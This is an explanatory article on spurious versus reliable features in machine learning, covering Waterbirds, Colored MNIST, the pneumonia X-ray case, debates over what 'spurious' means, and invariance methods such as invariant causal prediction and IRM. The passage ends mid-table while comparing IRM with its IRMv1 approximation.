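# Spurious and Reliable Features in Machine Learning, and How Context Changes Which Is Which

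## Features, environments and the usual division into spurious and reliable

Robust machine learning is the study of models that keep working when the data they are used on differ from their training data. Researchers in this field usually divide the features of an input into spurious features, which a model should ignore, and reliable features, which it should use. The standard example is a program that tells cows from camels in photographs, where the animal's shape is a reliable feature and the ground under it is a spurious one. Most photographed cows stand on grass and most photographed camels on sand, so a program that has learned to answer "cow" for green landscapes fails on a cow at the beach.

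### Features, labels and environments

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and predicts a label, such as the species of an animal or the presence of a disease. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can use for its prediction, such as the background of the photograph, the outline of the animal or the patient's blood pressure. Mathematically, a feature is a function that maps an input to a number. A neural network that classifies images learns its features from pixels during training, so researchers often find out only afterwards which features it relies on.

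Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, retell a case from radiology. In 2018, Zech and colleagues examined a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Heat maps showed that the network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, so it helped the network predict how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients.

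Each of those hospitals is an environment, or domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. Regions, years, cameras and experimental conditions can also be environments. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The mix of inputs can change, as when a camera moves from farmland to desert, or the relation between input and label can change, so that the same token position goes with a different rate of pneumonia. Accuracy on new data from the training environments is called in-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on data from other environments is called out-of-distribution accuracy.

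Standard practice hides differences between environments by shuffling the data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test fair for a model that will only ever see that mix, but it also removes the record of what stays the same from writer to writer and what changes.

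### Why ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It pools the data from all training environments and adjusts the model f to minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from the label yᵢ. ERM assumes, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states, that later data will follow the same distribution as the training data. If that were so, there would be no reason to ignore any informative feature. A feature that predicts the label lowers the average loss by the same amount whether it does so because of biology or because of where photographers tend to take their pictures.

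*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) considers a small model with two equally common labels and several two-valued features. Each feature agrees with the label with some probability p, independently of the others once the label is fixed. With unlimited data, ordinary training of a logistic classifier (a weighted vote passed through an S-shaped curve) gives each feature a vote of log(p/(1 − p)), which depends on how often the feature agrees with the label but not on whether that agreement will last. A feature that agrees 75% of the time gets a vote of about 1.1, one that agrees 95% of the time gets about 2.9, and only a feature that agrees exactly half the time gets none.

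That account explains why a classifier relies on the background when the reliable feature is imperfect, but not why it would do so when a cow's shape is enough to identify it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied such easy tasks. In one experiment they sorted MNIST digits into two classes, represented them so that a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly, and attached an extra number to imitate a background colour. They raised the agreement between this number and the label in training from 50% to 100%, and reversed it completely in the test. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training agreement rose, although the digits alone were always enough to separate the classes. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to two imbalances that the correlation creates in the training data, one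 geometric and one statistical, and show that linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious feature in easy tasks with neither imbalance.

Neural networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a strong version of this for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network batch by batch. In their set-up, the true label depends on whether two input values differ, so a model must combine the two to work it out. A third value, the shortcut, agrees with the label in almost every example. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and this hinders it from learning the true rule. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to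 zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. Where the share stays constant, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule without forgetting the shortcut.

### Two test cases: Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Two artificial datasets recur throughout this literature, and both let the experimenter set the strength of the misleading correlation by hand.

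Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study reliance on backgrounds. They took photographs from a bird collection that comes with an exact outline of every bird, cut the birds out, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. (The sorting was not perfect: the original script matched parts of names, so that the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, which contain the letters "tern", ended up among the waterbirds.) The water scenes show oceans and lakes, the land scenes forests. In the training set 95% of the birds of each class have the matching background. In the test set each class appears equally often on both. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting group sizes:

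| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and on exactly half of the test images. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the main measure in work on Waterbirds, was only 60.0%. The average is high despite this because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, where the rare combinations hardly count. The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that held for new ones.

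The 60% depends on the training recipe. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while ExMap reports 76.8% for its own ordinary baseline. The few exceptions in the training set also matter. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), ordinary training reaches 74.9% on the worst group with them and 33.4% without them. Larger pretrained networks help too. On a harder version of Waterbirds, with a watermark as a second misleading cue, Alavi measured 54.7% for a small network and 85.4% for a large one. When Alavi randomized both background and watermark during training, all of these networks reached at least 97%, so even the small one was able to recognize the birds themselves.

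To make Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another. They then flipped the label at random in 25% of cases, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time, and no model can do better from shape alone. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

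Colour agrees with the label in 85% of examples when the two training environments are pooled in equal parts. Colour alone is right in about 21% of all training examples (0.85 × 0.25), and shape alone in about 11% (0.15 × 0.75), so colour is more often right when the two conflict. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to follow colour every time, and that rule scores 10% in the test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way came close to this rule, scoring 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% of random guessing. A network given only grey digits scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

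The two datasets differ in how much training accuracy a model loses by ignoring the misleading feature. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, apart from a few labelling errors such as misclassified meadowlarks, so a perfect bird recognizer would lose nothing by ignoring the background. In Colored MNIST, a model that ignores colour loses about ten points of accuracy in the training environments but gains about 65 points in the test environment.

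### The usual division and its appeal

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the task as identifying which properties of the training data reflect spurious correlations, such as landscapes, and which represent "the phenomenon of interest", such as animal shapes. Nagarajan and colleagues take the classifier that does best in the worst possible environment, call the features it uses invariant, and call all the rest spurious. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) divides everything in the input that is informative about the label into stable and unstable features. More recently, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, write the input as a pair, a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the target during training but none in later use. Researchers mean different things by "spurious", as Bell and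 Wang document, and they define invariance in more than one way, but all these versions assign each feature to one category and keep it there.

Arjovsky and colleagues want a model whose error is as low as possible in the worst environment that could arise, but no one can train on environments that nobody has observed. The division into spurious and reliable features is appealing because it replaces this goal with a search for features whose relation to the label holds everywhere. Changes in the other features can't harm a model built on those alone. In Colored MNIST, for example, a rule based on shape is 75% accurate whether colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, half the time or never. The division also lets people use what they already know. Someone who knows that scenery has no bearing on a bird's species can replace the scenery and train on the result.

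Tanaka and colleagues give an example where this works as intended. Their models predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a given mathematical function. Some such algorithms consider only which of two candidate solutions is better, not by how much, so stretching the function's values without changing their order doesn't change how these algorithms behave. A model using all features explained 85% of the variation in the algorithms' relative performance on the original functions and 23% on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter explained 45% on both. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that models "should rely only on information that the algorithms use". This advice is sound here because we can tell from the algorithms' design what is irrelevant before looking at the data, which we cannot do for photographs or traffic scenes.

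### The neighbouring car

Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contextual Reliability* that a "clear dichotomy" between spurious and reliable features is often unrealistic. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating expert drivers. One feature it can use is the speed of the car in the next lane. Cars in neighboring lanes mostly speed up and slow down together, so this feature predicts the right action well in the training data.

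Copying the neighbouring car is still dangerous. If it runs a red light, the self-driving car must not follow. If it slows down to turn left, a self-driving car going straight has no reason to brake, and may be hit from behind if it brakes suddenly. These cases suggest that the neighbouring car's speed is a spurious feature, like the grass in pictures of cows, and the usual remedy would be to train the model to ignore it.

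At a crosswalk, however, the neighbour may be braking for a pedestrian whom the self-driving car cannot see. The neighbour's speed is then evidence of the pedestrian and a reason to stop. A model that always ignores this feature may drive into the crosswalk, although one that always uses it will brake for cars that are merely turning. Ghosal and colleagues make the same point about the backgrounds of photographs, which people use to identify objects that are partly hidden or hard to make out. Under the usual division, the neighbour's speed must be labelled either spurious or reliable in every context, and it is not clear that either label is correct.

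## What researchers mean when they call a feature spurious

Whether the neighbouring car's speed is a spurious feature depends partly on what "spurious" means. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither quantity influences the other, so that the correlation comes from chance or from a common cause. The neighbour's braking is spurious by that definition even at the crosswalk, where it is most useful, because the pedestrian is a common cause who both makes the neighbour brake and makes it right for the self-driving car to stop. Machine learning researchers often use the word more loosely, and for several reasons.

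### Chance, common causes and the tides

Chance correlations fade as data accumulate. If 10,000 features are unrelated to the label, the strongest correlation between any of them and the label will be about 0.4 in a sample of 100 examples, but only about 0.04 in a sample of 10,000. A correlation produced by a common cause persists as the sample grows, as long as the cause keeps acting as before.

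The moon is a common cause of tides and bright nights: its gravity raises the tides, and the sunlight it reflects brightens the night. Around full moon, nights are brightest and the sea rises highest and falls lowest, which is called a spring tide. (Spring tides also come at new moon, when nights are darkest.) Neither the light nor the tide influences the other, so lighting the beach artificially would not change the tide. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a bright moonlit night is still good evidence of a spring tide.

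At least one insect, a seashore midge, depends on moonlight. In *How Light at Night Sets the Circalunar Clock in the Marine Midge*, Peralta, Feunteun and colleagues (2024) study how the midge times its emergence with an internal clock that runs on a lunar or half-lunar cycle and is set by light at night. According to *Timing the tides*, a study of the same species, the submerged larvae can probably sense moonlight only when low tide falls around midnight. This happens at different points of the lunar cycle on different coasts, and populations have evolved different delays between the light and their emergence, which fit their local tides well. Moonlight is therefore a useful cue on each of these coasts, but the right response to it varies.

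### Four grounds for the label

Bell and Wang surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious", in an article first titled *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*. They found 713 papers, sampled 200 and analysed 65. For each paper, they recorded the grounds given for calling a correlation spurious, or the lack of a definition. The four grounds they distinguish are relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness.

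Izmailov and colleagues (2022) describe spurious features as "not inherently relevant to the learning problem". Bell and Wang object that relevance depends on the task, which researchers tend to leave vague. Their example is the tench, a freshwater fish and one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Many of its tench pictures show an angler holding up the catch, and networks learn to associate the person with the label. For *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), researchers altered images just enough to make a network answer "tench", and human fingers and even faces appeared in some of them. The fingers are irrelevant if the task is to name the fish, but to the angler, the picture shows a person proud of a catch. ImageNet allows only one label per picture, and its list includes "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler"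 or "person".

Other papers call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalize. Yang and colleagues (2023) define spurious correlations as those that hold in "training but not in test data". *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, similarly calls features spurious because their link to the label tends to change under real-world shifts. Bell and Wang criticize researchers for rarely specifying which shifts they mean. Photographs from another city and photographs from another continent both count as a natural change of data, but a correlation may hold in one set but not the other.

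Geirhos and colleagues (2020) use human-likeness to judge networks that recognize objects by texture instead of shape. They argue that such a network is not doing object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". Bell and Wang reply that nobody has a complete account of human vision to compare with. Most psychological research has used subjects from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the experiments elsewhere. Matching human vision is also not always the goal, since many medical systems are meant to notice what doctors miss.

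Some researchers, such as Wang and colleagues (2019), worry about harm, warning that models sensitive to spurious correlations "risk amplifying societal stereotypes". Bell and Wang find that researchers disagree about what counts as harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the pictures of blond people show women, so a network trained to recognize hair colour also learns to use gender. Researchers call this correlation spurious because gender is a protected attribute, but Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to do much harm. Relying on a correlation does more damage in filters for abusive comments. Online abuse often targets minorities, so the correlation between mentions of a minority and abuse is real and stable, but a filter that relies on it will delete harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

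Some of the quotations that Bell and Wang collect are about why spurious features matter rather than what makes a feature spurious. For instance, Nagarajan and colleagues mention that relying on such features may be unfair to minority groups, but their formal definition concerns accuracy in new environments. The survey is therefore better evidence of several motives among researchers than of four rival definitions.

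### Where the grounds disagree

The metal token in the chest X-rays seems like a feature that everyone would reject, though the usual retelling simplifies the original study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained one network to detect pneumonia and another to identify the hospital. The heat maps that revealed the token came from the second network, which was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two largest sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). This network could also identify the hospital without the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 patches, an average of 36 patches per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

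Zech and colleagues showed that the pneumonia network exploited differences between hospitals, though they did not show that it used the token. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. The usual score for such a network is the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the two hospitals' combined data.

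They then drew sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from these hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the same two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

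Judging this cue and three others by causality and by each of Bell and Wang's grounds gives conflicting verdicts:

| Cue, and what it predicts | Causality | Relevance | Generalizability | Human-likeness | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token, for pneumonia | Spurious (common cause: the hospital) | Spurious | Acceptable in the same hospitals, spurious in others | Spurious | Spurious if it leads to missed cases |
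| Angler, for a tench | Spurious (common cause: the fishing trip) | Spurious if the task is to name the fish | Acceptable for anglers' photographs, spurious under water | Acceptable as a hint of some fish | Acceptable |
| Bright moonlight, for a spring tide | Spurious (common cause: the moon) | Acceptable | Acceptable on one coast, under clear skies | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Patient's sex, for breast cancer | Acceptable (sex influences the risk) | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Spurious under a ban on protected attributes |

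Moonlight is spurious only by the causal definition. Sex, as a predictor of breast cancer, is spurious only by the definition based on harm, because a model that relies heavily on it may miss cancers in men, who account for about one case in a hundred. But a model that ignores sex will overestimate the risk of almost every man.

A correlation can also hold and still be of no use, as with the token. The pneumonia network trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on their X-rays mixed together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Networks trained at a single hospital scored about the same (0.802 and 0.750). Recognizing the hospital had helped the network rank one hospital's patients above the other's, a comparison doctors don't need to make.

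Zech and colleagues warn that models that exploit common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a tube on an X-ray may predict a collapsed lung in every hospital. But a network that relies on tubes will miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### Is spuriousness in the eye of the beholder?

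Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" and is rarely a property of the data. Their best argument concerns generalizability. If a classifier chooses between two labels and is right 97% of the time, it will be right 3% of the time on data with the same inputs and every label reversed. Labels can be reversed for any classifier, so none has a worst-case accuracy above 50% over all possible distributions, which a coin toss also achieves. If a correlation had to hold under every possible distribution to count as reliable, all correlations would be spurious, including the one between a bird's shape and its species.

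Researchers respond by specifying which distributions matter. Arjovsky and colleagues, for example, consider only changes that do not interfere with the label itself, which requires a causal account of how the data arise. Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2022) suggest that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define the tests. A hospital that buys a pneumonia detector might care only about its own patients over the next few years.

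Once researchers have specified the distributions, they can measure whether a feature helps. For example, Hohman and colleagues (2019) had concluded from visualizations that a network relied on hands to recognize tench, a kind of fish, which suggests that it would fail on any tench without a person. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this on photographs from Google Images. The network recognized 40 of 40 tench that people were holding and 39 of 40 in nets, and its accuracy dropped only for tench under water. These samples are small, but they indicate that the missing hands were not the main problem. The drop in accuracy would matter to someone working with underwater footage but not to someone sorting pictures of landed fish.

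How much a model relies on a feature is a separate question from whether it should. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi had crowd workers label the features of a trained network as core or spurious, then added noise to the image regions where each feature appeared. For the oystercatcher, a wading bird, noise on one feature labeled core lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, while the same level of noise on one labeled spurious lowered it by 71. Reliance also differs between models. *SpurLens* (2025) compares how often models that process both images and text recognize an object with and without a given cue nearby. Of 32 candidate cues for the tench, a fish, the one with the largest effect was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for two more. These effects ranged from 5 to 22 percentage points.

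Bell and Wang are right that people must choose the task and the distributions, but those choices don't settle the question of harm. With abusive comments, the correlation may hold on every website that matters, and the operator must still decide how many wrongful deletions are acceptable. Once people have specified the task, the distributions and how much each kind of error matters, they can still be wrong about whether a feature helps, as with the photographs of netted tench. The claim that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder therefore goes too far if it means that any verdict is as good as another.

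### Measuring the spuriousness of a dataset

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, try to put a number on spuriousness before anyone trains a model. They start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y, a foreground F (such as the bird) and a background B, they split the total information into four parts:

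I(Y; F, B) = Uniq(F) + Uniq(B) + Red + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either feature, as when the bird and the scenery each reveal the label. Unique information (Uniq) is available from only one of them. Synergistic information (Syn) is available only when a model combines the two, as when the neighbouring car's braking becomes informative when considered with the crosswalk.

The information in the foreground alone is Uniq(F) + Red, and the information in the background alone is Uniq(B) + Red. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so one of the unknowns has to be defined separately. In a standard definition from Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), Uniq(B) is the least information about the label that the background adds to the foreground, min I_Q(Y; B | F), across all joint distributions Q that preserve how each feature separately relates to the label.

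In the 2024 version of *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets*, the measure of spuriousness is simply Uniq(B). To estimate it, Halder and colleagues cut each image into foreground and background, sort the pieces into clusters of similar appearance, and count how often each pair of clusters occurs with each label. They tested the measure on Waterbirds and on two versions of Dominoes, a dataset of images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck, where the digit is the misleading cue. They compared the original data with a balanced version, in which every combination of cue and label is equally common:

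| Dataset | Uniq(B), original | Uniq(B), balanced | Worst-group accuracy, original | Worst-group accuracy, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 | 0.0001 | 29.8% | 86.6% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 | 0.0002 | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 | 0.246 | 79.8% | 86.9% |

Within each dataset, worst-group accuracy is higher when the background has less unique information. The measure is a poor predictor of differences in accuracy between datasets. The original versions of Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have almost the same value, but their worst-group accuracies are 61 points apart. The value of 0.246 for the balanced version of Dominoes 2.0 is also puzzling, because exact balancing leaves the digit with no information about the vehicle. This value must come from imperfect balancing or from errors in the estimate.

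The Waterbirds figures also depend on how the method summarizes the birds. The bird determines the label almost perfectly, so the background's true unique information, meaning what it adds once the bird is known, is close to zero. Halder and colleagues instead estimated 0.167 bits of unique information for the background and less than a millionth of a bit for the bird. Their clusters evidently separate forests from lakes but not gulls from sparrows. The measure therefore reflects how easy information is to extract from the images as well as what the images contain. It may still be a useful warning, because neural networks also tend to learn the easy feature first.

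The 2025 version replaces Uniq(B) with a new measure, which Halder and colleagues chose after testing several candidates on simple examples and counterexamples. Across six datasets, the new measure is consistent with metrics of how well models generalize after training, such as worst-group accuracy.

The method requires someone to specify beforehand which part of the input is core and which is spurious. The four-part split treats F and B alike, so if a user swapped the names, the same calculation would give the information unique to the bird as the measure of spuriousness. Halder and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 version that identifying the core feature "is not always straightforward", and that small changes to a dataset can greatly alter the values. Choosing the core feature is easy for Waterbirds because the dataset's makers decided that the bird should determine the label, but for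 the self-driving car, someone would first have to decide whether the neighbour's speed belongs to the core.

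## Formal definitions of invariance

Halder and colleagues need someone to name the core feature beforehand. Other researchers look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several environments. They have defined "stays the same" in at least four ways, and a feature can satisfy one definition and violate another.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causes. Suppose a set of features S contains all the direct causes of the label Y. Then the distribution of Y given those features stays the same when someone interferes with other parts of the system, as long as they leave Y itself alone. Writing X_S for the features in S and E for the environment, the condition is:

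P(Y | X_S, E = e) is the same for every environment e, or in short Y ⊥ E | X_S

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once we know X_S, learning which environment an example came from gives us no more information about its label.

Peters and colleagues use this condition to search for causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the features, including the empty set. Its faster version fits one linear regression per subset to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. The method rejects the subsets that fail and reports only the features that all the remaining subsets share.

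For example, let X₁ be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness and X₂ a symptom:

X₁ = N(0, v), Y = X₁ + N(0, 1), X₂ = Y + N(0, 1)

Here N(0, v) is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance v. One hospital has v = 1 and another has v = 3, because exposure varies more among its patients. With unlimited data, the four tests come out as follows:

| Subset | Best prediction of Y (v = 1; v = 3) | Variance of the errors (v = 1; v = 3) | Result |
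|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0; 0 | 2; 4 | Rejected |
| X₁ | X₁; X₁ | 1; 1 | Kept |
| X₂ | 0.67 X₂; 0.80 X₂ | 0.67; 0.80 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ in both | 0.5; 0.5 | Kept |

X₁ is the only variable in both subsets that pass, so the method returns X₁. The symptom belongs to a stable set here because the hospitals differ only in exposure. If a third hospital recorded the symptom less precisely, with an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the best prediction there would be 0.8 X₁ + 0.2 X₂, and the test would reject the pair.

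If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every feature the method reports is a true cause. Whenever the set of true causes passes its test, any feature shared by all the passing subsets must be a true cause. The guarantee depends only on that one test, so testing many subsets doesn't weaken it.

However, the method may miss causes. With a single environment, the empty set satisfies the condition, so the method normally identifies no causes. Adding environments can only expand the set of causes it can identify. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, intervening on each feature in a separate experiment is enough to identify all the causes, and sometimes intervening on a single well-placed cause is enough.

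Users don't need to know how the environments differ, but they must be able to assume that the environment doesn't act on the label directly. The main version of the method also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the label and its causes. Users can't create environments by sorting the data by the label or its effects. For example, splitting patients by their symptoms would change the relation between exposure and illness within each group. The method also needs meaningful variables that someone has already measured, and not too many of them, since twenty features have about a million subsets. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, and no single pixel identifies a cow.

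### The worst-case guarantee for causal features

Arjovsky and colleagues give a stronger reason to predict from causes. They want a low error in the worst environment, which means minimizing max_e Rᵉ(f), where Rᵉ(f) is the average loss of a predictor f in environment e. They state without proof that a predictor achieves this if and only if it predicts the average label given the label's direct causes and uses nothing else. The toxin example shows why this should hold.

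Take any prediction of the form aX₁ + bX₂, and an environment in which something fixes the symptom at a value c, whatever the severity of the illness. The average squared error is then:

(1 − a)² v + b² c² + 1

The error grows without limit as c grows if b is not zero, and as v grows if a is not 1. X₁ is therefore the only predictor with a bounded error, and its error is 1 in every environment.

This argument assumes that the model can observe all the causes. If a second toxin goes unrecorded and is more common in some hospitals, patients with the same X₁ will be sicker there, and X₁ alone will not be a stable predictor. The argument also assumes that the mechanism that produces the label stays fixed, apart from limited changes in the amount of noise. A new drug that weakens the toxin's effect would make the old rule wrong even though the rule uses only causes.

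The last assumption is that interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. Suppose instead that only the exposure and the precision of the symptom can change, and that the symptom's error variance never exceeds 4. The prediction 0.8 X₁ + 0.2 X₂ then has a worst-case error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. As the limit on the error variance rises, the best weight on the symptom shrinks towards zero. Ignoring symptoms altogether is therefore right only if they might become arbitrarily misleading, which seems too pessimistic for most hospitals.

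It is also often unclear which features are causes. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students. One recalls a lecture in which Bernhard Schölkopf called reading handwritten digits an anti-causal problem, because the writer's intended digit produced the pixels. The other replies that people label images by looking at them, so the pixels cause the label. This second view does not fit an X-ray labelled by biopsy, where the tumour causes the shadow on the image. A predictor restricted to causes would have to ignore that shadow.

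### Invariant risk minimization

Because photographs don't come with a list of meaningful variables, Arjovsky and colleagues let the model learn its own. A representation Φ maps each input to a set of learned features, and a classifier w maps these features to a prediction. Their method, invariant risk minimization or IRM, looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

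minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The notation w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. For the usual losses, the constraint holds exactly when the average label among inputs with the same representation, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], is equal in all the training environments where h occurs. This is weaker than the condition of Peters and colleagues, which requires the whole conditional distribution to be equal. If illness severity varied more in one hospital for reasons unrelated to exposure, invariant causal prediction would reject X₁, but IRM would accept it because the average severity at each level of exposure would still be the same across hospitals.

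Solving this problem directly is hard, since checking a single representation means finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

In this version, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. If raising or lowering w slightly would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to w is not zero there, and the objective adds a penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

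On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where ordinary training reached 17.1%. However, the comparison gives IRM an advantage. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM network's settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, which would be impossible with a truly new environment.

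### How many environments IRM needs

Two training environments may have been enough for Colored MNIST because colour is its only unstable feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs when there are more unstable features. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1 and every feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on y. The stable features have mean y·μ_c in every environment, while the d unstable features have mean y·μ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. The classifier's input is a mixture of all these features.

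If the mixture and the representation are both linear, the solution to IRM's objective is the best predictor based on the stable features if and only if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, the solution also uses unstable features and has a lower training loss than the predictor IRM is supposed to find.

For example, suppose photographs of cows and camels have two unstable features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. In one country, being a cow shifts greenness by 3 and brightness by 1, and being a camel shifts them by the same amounts in the opposite direction. In a second country, the shifts are 1 and 3. The sum of the two features shifts by 4 in both countries, so if the noise is the same, one classifier based on the sum is optimal in both. IRM's constraint allows this classifier, even though the sum might shift by −4 in a country where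 cows graze on dry land under dark skies. Training data from a third country with shifts of 2 and 1 would exclude it, along with every other combination of the two features.

Each new environment removes about one such combination, so a model of photographs with a thousand unstable features would need more than a thousand environments. Most datasets have far fewer. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved that IRM succeeds in a linear setting with enough environments, but they did not establish what happens with too few, and hoped that two would often be enough.

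For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that training on even many environments may not help unless they nearly cover the range of possible environments. They construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs close to the training environments and all the features for other inputs. When there are many unstable features, almost all training examples fall in the first group, so the IRMv1 penalty is nearly zero. In a distant environment where the unstable features reverse their relation to the label, a predictor using this representation can be wrong about 97.5% of the time. The proof shows that IRM's objective cannot reliably distinguish such a predictor from a good one, but not that training a network would produce one.

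### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding more training environments of the same kind does not fix. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, digit and colour, and a label, each with the value 1 or −1. The digit agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. The digit, which is the stable feature, now also predicts the label better than the colour does in training, so the task should be easier than the original.

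They computed the best predictors exactly, with half the squared error as the loss. The table gives their outputs when the digit points to the label 1, and "strict IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as λ grows:

| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if it disagrees | Loss in training (80%; 75%) | Loss in test (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15; 0.16 | 0.28 |
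| IRM as defined | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18; 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Strict IRM with the volume control | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15; 0.17 | 0.38 |

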